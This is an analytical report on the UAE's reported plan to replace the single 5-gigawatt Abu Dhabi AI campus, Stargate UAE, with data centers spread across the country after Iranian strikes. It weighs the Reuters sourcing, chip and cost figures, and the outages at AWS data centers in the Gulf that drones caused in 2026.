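# The UAE's plan to replace a single Abu Dhabi AI campus with data centers across the country

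## The Abu Dhabi campus as first planned

The UAE-US AI Campus is a project to build 5 gigawatts of data centers for artificial intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. The original plan put them all on one site in Abu Dhabi. After Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states, the project will now likely become a network of data centers across the country, according to four of the six unnamed sources in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (11 September 2026).

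### The May 2025 announcement

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, which the Emirati AI company G42 would build and run in partnership with several US companies. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, put the American role more strongly. "American companies will operate the data centres," he said, according to *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a report by the Emirati state news agency, WAM.

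The two governments reserved the capacity for US hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud services, such as Microsoft and Google) and for approved cloud providers. These companies could serve nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of Abu Dhabi. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power and share its site with a science park.

The campus was announced as 26 square kilometers, but Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, gave its area as 19.2, about a quarter less. Cabral was covering a speech by the minister, Omar Al Olama, but does not quote him giving that figure, only describing the campus as "larger than Monaco". Cabral does not explain the difference, which could reflect a smaller plot or a different way of drawing the boundary.

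### What a gigawatt of capacity means

Developers measure a data center by the electric power it can draw, because power limits how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The National's *How Stargate UAE outsizes the world's largest data centres* (2025) compares 1 gigawatt to the electricity use of a city the size of San Francisco. The same article puts the total capacity of Khazna, G42's data center developer and already one of the largest in the Middle East, at nearly 450 megawatts. The campus would have about eleven times that capacity. Running in full, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

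Lennart Heim, then an AI researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated in a post quoted by the Emirati newspaper Aletihad that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That works out to 2 kilowatts per chip, which has to cover the chip itself and its share of the servers, network and cooling.

The National also printed the 2.5 million figure, but earlier in the same article it gave one million top-end chips per gigawatt, which would make 5 million for the campus. Heim's 2.5 million fits the evidence from real projects much better. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*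 (2026) equates 35,000 chips of the same Blackwell generation with a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would support only 1.75 million. The campus as planned therefore meant about 2 million chips, give or take a few hundred thousand, and later chips that draw more power would lower the count.

The May 2025 announcements also leave unclear what "capacity" means. It could be the power that reaches the computers or all the power the facility draws, including for cooling. The research group Epoch AI, in its directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, counts the first gigawatt of the campus as power for the computers alone. Engineers call the ratio of total use to computer use power usage effectiveness, or PUE. If Epoch AI is right and the PUE were 1.3 (a value picked only for illustration), that gigawatt would need 1.3 gigawatts of supply.

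### The campus, Stargate UAE and the first 200 megawatts

On 22 May 2025, a week after the campus was unveiled, G42 and five foreign companies announced its first phase, called Stargate UAE. This phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster, and its first block, of 200 megawatts, is due in 2026. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025) gives the sizes of the campus, the cluster within it and the cluster's first block. The chip counts below use the 2 kilowatts per chip from Heim's estimate.

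| Part of the project | Capacity | Approximate chips | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus (the whole) | 5 gigawatts | 2.5 million | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
| Stargate UAE (first phase) | 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| First block of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 100,000 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Later phases | 4 gigawatts | 2 million | Not settled at launch |

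News reports often confuse Stargate UAE, OpenAI's 1-gigawatt cluster, with the whole 5-gigawatt campus. Cabral writes of a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE" costing more than $30 billion, while Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the 1-gigawatt phase, a fivefold difference in the price per gigawatt. The Emirati government's figures also differ from the companies'. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists 500 megawatts of capacity due in 2026, while the companies' own statements list 200. Under the reported revision, the later phases would move to other sites, so a reader who takes "Stargate UAE" to mean the whole campus would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's cluster is to be broken up.

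Some parts of the plan were also firmer than others. In May 2025 only the first 200 megawatts had a completion date, and the partners had not finalized the rest of the 1-gigawatt cluster, according to a Wall Street Journal account that the IEEE Communications Society reposted in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The Emiratis were still looking for tenants for the other 4 gigawatts. By October G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The 5-gigawatt figure was a goal with one confirmed anchor customer, so the later phases are probably easier to relocate than they would be if the whole campus were under contract.

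### Who does what

G42 leads the project and pays for the buildings, which Khazna develops. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, controls G42. The first block has two buildings, which Epoch AI has tracked in satellite images.

OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, with OpenAI as its main customer. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 computing systems. Cisco provides the network and what it calls zero-trust security, which checks every user and device at each request, including those already inside the network. Gulf Business' *Stargate UAE* describes the Japanese investor SoftBank as a "strategic partner" but doesn't specify its task.

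The statement "American companies will operate the data centres" is true of the first phase as planned, but those companies may not own the equipment. Epoch AI thinks G42 likely owns the chips that OpenAI will use. If so, G42 would bear most of the financial loss if a building burned down, while OpenAI would lose the computing power.

The name "Stargate UAE" may be falling out of use. Stargate is OpenAI's venture with Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure in the United States, and Abu Dhabi was to be its first site abroad. OpenAI has since pulled back from other international Stargate sites, and the campus has reportedly stopped using the name for its first phase, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Epoch AI was still using it in November 2026, and it remains the most recognizable label for the 1-gigawatt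 phase.

### Chips in exchange for alignment and investment

The UAE needed Washington's consent to fill such a campus, because Nvidia's best chips require US export approval. The Biden administration had restricted sales to the UAE for fear that the technology would reach China, and G42 was a large part of that worry. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), G42 had held stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that it had allegedly passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei that China's military then used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

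The May 2025 agreement offered a trade. On the American side, the reported terms were an import quota of 500,000 top-end Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies, according to Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to fill about 1 gigawatt a year, so the quota and the campus were on roughly the same scale. (The US has since lifted the licensing requirement, in July 2026.)

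In return, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Taken literally, this means that building 5 gigawatts in the UAE would require at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. The wording covers data centers anywhere in the UAE, so spreading the later phases over several sites would not by itself reduce the obligation. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of US technology.

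Reuters adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. This is the least documented part of the exchange. Neither the White House fact sheet nor the Emirati foreign ministry's short statement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), mentions the UAE's ties with China. Reuters's description seems fair if it refers only to AI. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials told visiting researchers they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States. In KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute similarly interpreted the May deal as aligning the UAE with American standards in computing, cloud services and chip supply while leaving its trade with China intact.

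### Why one large site looked attractive

In their launch statement, the partners celebrated the size of the campus but did not argue for building on one site rather than several. The reasons for a single site have to be inferred from how such projects work, and some are more convincing than others.

Land is the weakest of the reasons for building in Abu Dhabi. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both advertised abundant land and energy, as Fattah and colleagues note, and a developer can hardly assemble 26 square kilometers next to most big cities. But cheap land saves little money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center and found that national differences in land and labor costs barely change the result, because most of the spending goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. The desert did offer room to repeat the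 same building many times without looking for a new plot.

Speed matters much more in that model. A one-year delay costs a US data center of that size about $550 million over its life, or some 5.5 percent of its value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Before the war, the UAE's selling point was that it took around 22 months to get a data center running, compared with 24 in the United States. A single campus saves time because the developer has to arrange only one large power connection, one set of permits and one construction workforce, and each new building can use what is already there. But buildings that share a substation can also lose power at the same time, which engineers call common-cause failure.

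A single perimeter also suited the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that diversion was easy to prevent because an inspector could visit a data center and count the server racks. Patel and colleagues agreed that physical inspection was essential, since anyone with access to a chip can fake the location its software reports. Counting racks at one site is simpler than at ten, each with its own guards and staff. That advantage may have shrunk since then, because G42 is piloting a system that would show US partners in real time where American chips are and who is using them. The system would have to withstand the kind of spoofing that Patel and colleagues describe.

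Training an AI model also depends on fast links between chips. Training splits the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results, and they can all end up waiting for the slowest exchange. Short cables inside one campus keep those waits small and make very high data rates affordable. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is far less demanding of these links because each request needs only a small group of chips and different requests can go to different buildings.

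The partners and governments publicly promoted the campus mainly for inference. The partners promised "low latency inferencing", and the governments spoke of serving half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. Light takes about 16 milliseconds to cover 3,200 kilometers of optical fiber, so a user in Nairobi or Mumbai would not notice whether an answer came from Abu Dhabi or from another emirate an hour's drive away. Serving the region was a reason to build in the UAE, but it gave little reason to put all 5 gigawatts on the same 10 square miles. The technical case for a single site depends almost entirely on how much of the campus its tenants would want for training.

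## What Reuters reported in September 2026, and how firm it is

All the evidence for the change of plan comes from one news story, which Reuters published on 11 September 2026 after speaking to six unnamed people. Reuters wrote that nobody had reported the likely changes before. The Middle East news site Al-Monitor reprinted the story as *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), by Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, and Singapore's Straits Times carried the same text. The reprints rely on the same six sources, so they don't independently confirm the story.

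### Who said what

Reuters states how many people stand behind almost every claim, and the numbers vary a good deal.

| Claim | Sources | How definite |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE is revising the plan because of the war | Six | Already happening |
| The project will become a network of data centers across the UAE | Four | Likely |
| Some facilities will go underground | Four | Under consideration |
| The redesign includes air defenses: drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Three | Already happening |
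| The first phase will continue on its site, with changes to protect it from air attack | Two | Expected |
| The rest of the project will go to multiple locations | Two | Likely |
| Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, will go inside mountains | Two | Under consideration |
| Builders will use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One | Likely |

These counts overlap, so they can't be added up. The four people who described a network are among the six who described a revision, and one well-informed executive could be a source for half the rows. The other two didn't necessarily disagree about the network. They may not have known about it, or they may not have given Reuters permission to use the detail.

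The six sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had heard about the deliberations. At least four of the six were therefore not Emirati officials, though the others may include one. Outsiders probably learned of the plan second-hand, and several could have heard about it in the same briefing, which would make the six sources weaker evidence than they seem. But a US official, a diplomat and an executive have different employers and interests, so it's hard to see why they would all mislead a reporter in the same direction.

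The four sources' statements that dispersal is likely are good evidence of which way Emirati officials were leaning in September. They are much weaker evidence of what will be built, and more sources of the same kind would not strengthen that evidence, because the officials had apparently not made up their minds.

Reuters's wording on air defenses also shifts. Early in the story, they are among the measures that authorities are "considering", but further down, three sources describe them as already part of the redesign. Those three may have known more than the others, or the wording may just be loose. It is safer to rely on the earlier account, that air defenses are under consideration.

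The report that part of the project will stay and part will move comes from only two people, an industry executive and someone else who had been briefed. The later phases total 4 gigawatts, but Reuters never writes that this amount will move.

There is some physical evidence that the first phase will stay. Epoch AI saw two partly built buildings in satellite images from November 2025, which a developer is unlikely to abandon. But those buildings are only the first 200 megawatts, and Epoch AI saw no clear sign that work on others had begun. The claim that the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE will stay therefore rests mainly on the two sources.

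Daniel Benaim is the only outside expert Reuters quotes by name. He handled the Arabian Peninsula at the State Department under President Biden and is now at the Middle East Institute. He called changes to harden critical infrastructure "vitally necessary" and expected every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk. His comments make the story more plausible, but he was speaking about the Gulf in general and did not claim to know the plan. He was also talking about hardening, which the UAE could do without moving anything.

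### What the report leaves open

Reuters could not determine how close the Emirati authorities were to finishing a new master plan, or how much the changes might affect costs and timelines. Its sources said officials began their review soon after Iran started firing on the Gulf states, in a war that began in February. By September the review had probably been going on for about half a year.

Reuters also doesn't name any new sites or report how many there would be or how large. Four gigawatts could mean four sites of 1 gigawatt each or twenty of 200 megawatts, which would be very different to power and connect. It's unclear whether the total is still 5 gigawatts. Reuters uses that figure for the project as a whole, but none of its sources is on record saying the new plan keeps it.

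"Spread across the UAE" could mean sites in several of the seven emirates or sites in different parts of Abu Dhabi, which has more than 80 percent of the country's land. The "multiple locations" for the later phases could still include the present site, with a smaller share of the capacity.

After describing the idea of building inside mountains, Reuters notes that the UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountain ranges in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. This is background geography, and none of the sources named either emirate as a data center site.

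### The replies from G42 and OpenAI

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. It added, without elaborating, that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security and resilience standards expected of such infrastructure.

The first part of that reply is compatible with everything in the story, though it sounds like a denial. Reuters's sources expected the first phase, which is the part under construction, to go ahead as planned. To contradict the report, G42 would have had to say that all 5 gigawatts would still be built on the Abu Dhabi site. It could easily have said so, and the omission is mild evidence that the report is right.

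The second part is closer to Reuters's account because it includes the concession that security could change the details. But almost any operator of critical infrastructure could say the same in any year, so this only slightly supports the claim that a review is under way and doesn't support the claim that the review will end in dispersal.

OpenAI replied that it was cooperating with the UAE and reported "good progress" on the infrastructure and adoption that the country's AI plans require. A week earlier, its spokesperson had given nearly the same statement to Fattah and colleagues for a Bloomberg article on Gulf data centers in general. The company seems to have reused a prepared line, so the reply is very little evidence for or against the specific claims Reuters put to it. OpenAI's capacity is also in the first phase, so it could be satisfied with progress there whatever happens to the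 other 4 gigawatts.

The Emirati advanced technology ministry, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond to Reuters, and SoftBank declined to comment. I would not infer much from this, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they protect a site that Iran has threatened.

### Bloomberg's account a week earlier

On 4 September, Fattah and colleagues at Bloomberg reported that state-backed Emirati firms had kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus through the war, with added measures to protect workers at the war's peak. Their sources were also unnamed. Khazna said on the record that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter and had seen no slowdown in customer demand. The Emirati government did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

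The Bloomberg article describes a single campus "meant to add five gigawatts" and does not mention dispersal. The two accounts are consistent if Bloomberg's sources were describing the work under way and Reuters's sources were describing later phases that nobody has started. The omission is still slight evidence that the plan is not firm. Bloomberg's reporters were asking people close to the project about the effects of the war, and those people either did not know of a redesign or did not think it settled enough to mention.

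### The $30 billion and other errors in later coverage

Reuters gives a price of $30 billion for Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase, which its sources expect to stay where it is. It gives no price for the later phases. The most common mistake in the coverage is to apply the $30 billion to the project that the UAE is breaking up, as *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) did on the day of the Reuters story.

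The same confusion appeared before the dispersal story, in reports on the AI minister's January 2026 speech such as Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure*. The $30 billion figure fits the first gigawatt rather than all 5. Spread over 5 gigawatts, it would be $6 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt alone will cost $37.9 billion. The part that may move is therefore probably worth several times $30 billion.

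Some outlets also presented a likely change as a finished decision. Stan's subheading describes the campus as "becoming a network of smaller sites", although the article itself is more careful, explaining that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the plan and that Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved it. A Russian-language headline from the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il went further. *ОАЭ передумали строить "самый большой дата-центр на Ближнем Востоке"* (2026) translates as "The UAE has changed its mind about building 'the largest data center in the Middle East'". A reader could easily take this to mean that the UAE had canceled the project, but the summary beneath it describes only a quiet revision.

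Warner's Semafor article, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026), kept closer to the original Reuters report. Despite its headline, it describes underground construction as under consideration and the network as likely. Its only source on the data centers is Reuters.

Officials probably began their review before Iran threatened Stargate UAE, although Stan's full headline also says the UAE is splitting up the project "after Iran named it as a target", which suggests that the threat set off the redesign. Iran's armed forces released their video threatening the project in April. Reuters's sources say the review began soon after the first attacks on the Gulf states, and Iranian strikes had already damaged Amazon's data centers in March. The video may still have strengthened the case for moving.

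### No confirmation, denial or named site by December

As of 7 December 2026, neither the Emirati government nor any of the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the move to several sites, or named a new location. No other news organization had reported the plan from its own sources. The evidence that had appeared since September was indirect and conflicting.

The best support for Reuters's report comes from the planned relocation of Dubai's main airport. Paul Griffiths, the chief executive of Dubai Airports, told the Financial Times on the record that the move may include underground facilities, according to Warner. So planners of at least one major Emirati project are openly considering the kind of protection that Reuters's sources described. But putting part of an airport underground is very different from dividing a data center campus among several sites.

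G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke at the Dubai AI Festival on 26 October. Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, reported that he argued the country could export intelligence instead of energy. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), published the same day, describes a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi and does not mention spreading data centers across the country.

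EconoTimes's description closely matches G42's launch announcement of May 2025, and EconoTimes attributes it to the company, not to anything Xiao said at the festival. It is therefore weak evidence that the single site has survived. Zanon's article in The National a day later, which still referred to the UAE's "planned AI campus", is also weak evidence, because writers often keep using a project's established name while its design changes.

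Xiao's export ambitions give G42 a reason to keep the later phases in some form. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first phase alone will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. Ellison has an interest in the project, but if he is roughly right, much of the other 4 gigawatts would have to serve customers abroad.

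Xiao's latest statement sounds more like dispersal. On 7 December, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* ("The UAE is developing AI networks that extend to India", 2026) reported him as saying that the country was building data center complexes, in the plural. That would fit a network of sites, but it doesn't confirm one. It would also fit the data centers that the UAE was already building before anyone proposed dividing the campus, such as one in the emirate of Ajman that Epoch AI compares with the first buildings of Stargate UAE.

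One new site did appear in the news that day, but it seems to belong to a different project. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix Global AI has signed a framework agreement for the first part of Project Falcon, in an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. MEED names Centix as the developer, not G42 or Khazna. The campus could easily be mistaken for part of the reported network because Stargate UAE's first block is also 200 megawatts. A land allocation, grid connection or building contract for G42 or Khazna at a new location would be much better evidence that dispersal had begun.

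## The Iranian attacks that prompted the review

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider. This appears to be the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data center, according to The Stack, so it is the best evidence of what a similar attack could do to the campus.

### The war from February to December

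The war began on 28 February 2026 with a massive campaign of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026). The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states, launching 428 ballistic missiles and 345 drones on the first day alone, according to JINSA's *Iran’s Missile Launches Have Fallen Sharply Since Start of War, Data Shows*. (JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, is a Washington think tank.)

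Iran fired more drones and missiles at the UAE than at any other Arab state. Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states* counts 2,256 drones and 563 missiles, more than twice the total for Kuwait, which came second. By early May the attacks had killed 13people in the UAE and injured at least 227, according to *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, a JINSA update on the war (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026).

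The United States, Israel and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, and Trump later extended it indefinitely. The ceasefire did not stop the attacks entirely. Cicurel and colleagues counted 249 Iranian missiles and drones in the month that followed, and some of them hit the UAE on 4 May.

In April, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) also listed Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google among its possible targets. The same month, Iran's armed forces released the video that named Stargate UAE, with a map showing it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US forces. No known strike on the campus followed.

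In June the United States and Iran reached a deal to end the war, but it lasted only weeks. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" in July, and by 21 July US forces had bombed Iran for ten nights in a row, according to the CNBC report *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). That day the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles.

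CNBC could not verify the claim, and AWS does not appear to have confirmed any damage in July. In September, AWS acknowledged that several of its Bahrain sites had been damaged but did not say when. The region had already gone offline in April, so even a successful strike in July would have interrupted little, though it could have made repairs harder.

The fighting was still going on when Reuters reported the change of plan. In mid-September, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) described the situation as still escalating and further attacks on AWS sites as likely. By August the UAE had tentatively reopened channels with Iran while deepening its defense ties with Israel and the United States, according to The Irish Times' *The United Arab Emirates’ delicate balancing act* (2026). Arab News' *UAE says hoping for breakthrough yet ‘braced for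 the worst’* (2026) reported that on 1 November a senior Emirati official was hoping for a breakthrough but preparing for escalation.

Trump ruled out a deal with Iran at the start of December (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026, *Middle East conflict*). A few days later, US forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). As of 7 December, Iran's new supreme leader had not approved nuclear talks. Anyone choosing sites for the later phases has to assume that the attacks could resume during construction.

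### How availability zones are meant to work

AWS groups its data centers into regions, such as the UAE or Bahrain, and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, according to AWS's *Availability Zones*. Zones in the same region draw power from separate substations, and AWS updates their software at different times so that a faulty update can't break all of them at once.

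AWS puts its zones many kilometers apart, so that a single fire or flood is unlikely to reach two, but keeps them within 100 kilometers of each other to allow synchronous replication. In this method, a system confirms a save only after another zone also has a copy. Light covers 100 kilometers of fiber in about half a millisecond, so the extra wait is tiny. If the second copy were 3,000 kilometers away, every save would take some 30 milliseconds longer.

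AWS's list of hazards covers power and water failures, cut fiber, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. In theory, zones protect very well against the listed hazards. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of being down on any given day, and that the failures were independent. Two or more zones would then be down together on about 3 days in 10,000. The calculation fails if a single cause, such as war, can take out several zones.

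### The loss of two zones in the UAE

At around 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, "objects" struck a data center in one of the three zones of AWS's UAE region, causing sparks and fire, according to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Emergency crews cut the power to fight the fire. The outage then spread to a second zone, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026). The next morning, AWS also lost power in one zone in Bahrain.

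AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. Its notice of 3 March, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), described direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and a strike close to a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. A nearby strike can therefore put a data center out of action, and firefighting can ruin equipment that survived the explosion.

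About 60 AWS services failed or ran poorly. The third Emirati zone was working normally, but some services there had trouble because they depended on the other two. The faults also affected storage, databases and the console customers use to manage their systems, which made it harder for customers to move those systems elsewhere.

One likely reason for the wider failure is that many distributed databases keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and accept a change only when two copies agree. They keep working after losing one zone but stop accepting changes after losing two. AWS hasn't published a full explanation, but its engineers were changing the software of S3, its main storage service, to run on what was left, which suggests that the original design could not.

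By comparison, AWS lost only one zone in Bahrain at first, and the others coped roughly as AWS had designed them to after a single loss. AWS moved traffic away from the damaged zone and restored the controls for servers and networks in the others within about eight and a half hours of first reporting errors. Drone activity disrupted the region again later in March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In April a second zone failed, and the whole region went offline.

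### Customers and the long recovery

The outage spread to companies that ran their services on computers rented from AWS. Customers of the data company Snowflake could not reliably sign in or run queries, according to the company's incident log, *AWS* (2026). Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, which the bank blamed on a regional IT disruption without naming AWS.

AWS urged customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, but some could not legally do so. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers have to keep their data inside their own country. A network of sites within the UAE could give them a backup they can legally use, provided that the sites don't all fail together.

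On 2 March, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. By the end of April, it expected recovery to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as "resolved" on 21 April, after 50 days, but AWS can't have finished the repairs by then.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. One of them had been running normally in March, and AWS did not explain what had since gone wrong there. It promised news on restoring the UAE region "in the coming months" and an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

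By then, most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS customer notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The customers who permanently lost data were those with no copy outside the damaged sites.

AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services can withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The failure was mostly in the assumption that separate zones would not be damaged at the same time. A flood is unlikely to hit several zones, but an attacker can target them on the same day. A drone that can fly from Iran to one Emirati data center can also reach a second one 100 kilometers away.

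The reported plan to spread the campus across the UAE would still leave every site within range of Iranian drones and missiles. The benefit would have to come from making each hit less damaging and forcing Iran to hit more places.

### How many missiles and drones got through

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, published by the Middle East Institute on 22 May, Soliman (2026) reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May. Of these, 150 missiles and 253 drones hit something. Soliman converts these figures into interception rates of about 93 percent for missiles and 95 percent for drones, and concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

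Soliman gives no source for the numbers and doesn't list the countries they cover. He presents them as the record of the Gulf's defenses, but they almost certainly include Israel. The evidence is Jalal's country-by-country count for 28 February to 7 April, published in *DATA*, a personal newsletter.

| Country attacked | Drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,221 | 546 |
| Kuwait | 803 | 365 |
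| Saudi Arabia | 846 | 85 |
| Bahrain | 477 | 188 |
| Qatar | 111 | 205 |
| Total for these five Gulf states | 4,458 | 1,389 |
| Israel | about 765 | about 585–600 |
| Total with Israel | about 5,223 | about 1,974–1,989 |

Jalal's count for the five Gulf states is some 800 missiles short of Soliman's total. Adding Israel closes most of that gap and brings the drone count within 15 of Soliman's. The totals shouldn't match exactly, because Jalal's count stops a month earlier, includes some cruise missiles and leaves a few countries out of this breakdown. The counts are also rough. Jalal has 846 drones fired at Saudi Arabia, while Long War Journal has about 612.

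Soliman's numbers probably originated with JINSA, whose *Iran Projectile Tracker* covers fire by Iran and its proxies at US personnel, partners and interests across the Middle East, which would include both Israel and the Gulf. Robotics Press' *Deep Signal* attributes slightly lower totals to JINSA, 2,108 missiles and 4,962 drones, which might come from an earlier edition of the same count. However, Robotics Press is a weak source, and none of this confirms where Soliman got his numbers.

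If the total includes Israel, the 93 percent figure combines Israeli and Gulf states' results and can't be used as the UAE's own rate. The UAE accounts for only about a quarter of the missiles and just over two-fifths of the drones. Its own record is also incomplete because it stopped publishing interceptions after 9 March and reported only detections, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. CSIS also could not tell whether the Gulf states' figures included missiles and drones that US forces had shot down.

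Soliman's percentages also count every missile and drone that did not hit a target as intercepted, though some may have malfunctioned or crashed in the sea or desert. An average over ten weeks may also overstate how well the defenses worked during the heaviest attacks. Iran launched about a fifth of all the missiles on the first day, and Amazon's Emirati sites were hit on the second.

The conflict-monitoring group ACLED gives a very different figure. It found that defenses had intercepted 878 of 1,726 Iranian strikes by 2 June, or just over half, according to Newsweek's *100 Days of Iran War* (2026). The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because ACLED counts an attack as one strike even if it involves hundreds of drones. If defenders stop 19 of the 20 drones in a raid, they have stopped 95 percent of the drones, but the raid has still got through. ACLED's count may be more useful to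 the owner of a data center.

### Whether data centers are now deliberate targets

Haranas reports that the IRGC claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. That alone doesn't prove that the drones were aimed at the data centers, since Iran had an obvious interest in claiming a success afterwards. But by Soliman's figures, only 253 drones got through across the region in ten weeks, so two direct hits on Amazon's buildings in one country and a near miss in another, all within about a day, are hard to explain by chance. The threats in April and the claim in July also suggest that the strikes were deliberate.

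Iran's motive is less clear. Soliman thinks Tehran wanted to frighten investors away from an industry the Gulf states are counting on to replace oil. If he is right, a single 5-gigawatt campus would be an unusually attractive target, and dividing it would make it less attractive. But if Iran was attacking Amazon as an American military supplier, as the IRGC said, smaller data centers run by American companies would remain targets wherever the UAE put them. The map showing Stargate UAE near Al Dhafra fits the military explanation better, though Iran could easily have had both motives.

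The military connection also makes the law less clear. Soliman argues that a data center that trains battlefield AI or runs military logistics is neither purely civilian nor clearly military, and that international law has not settled how to treat it. The Emirati idea of putting the military's data inside mountains might help a little if it kept military work out of the commercial buildings, though Iran would still have to know and care about the separation.

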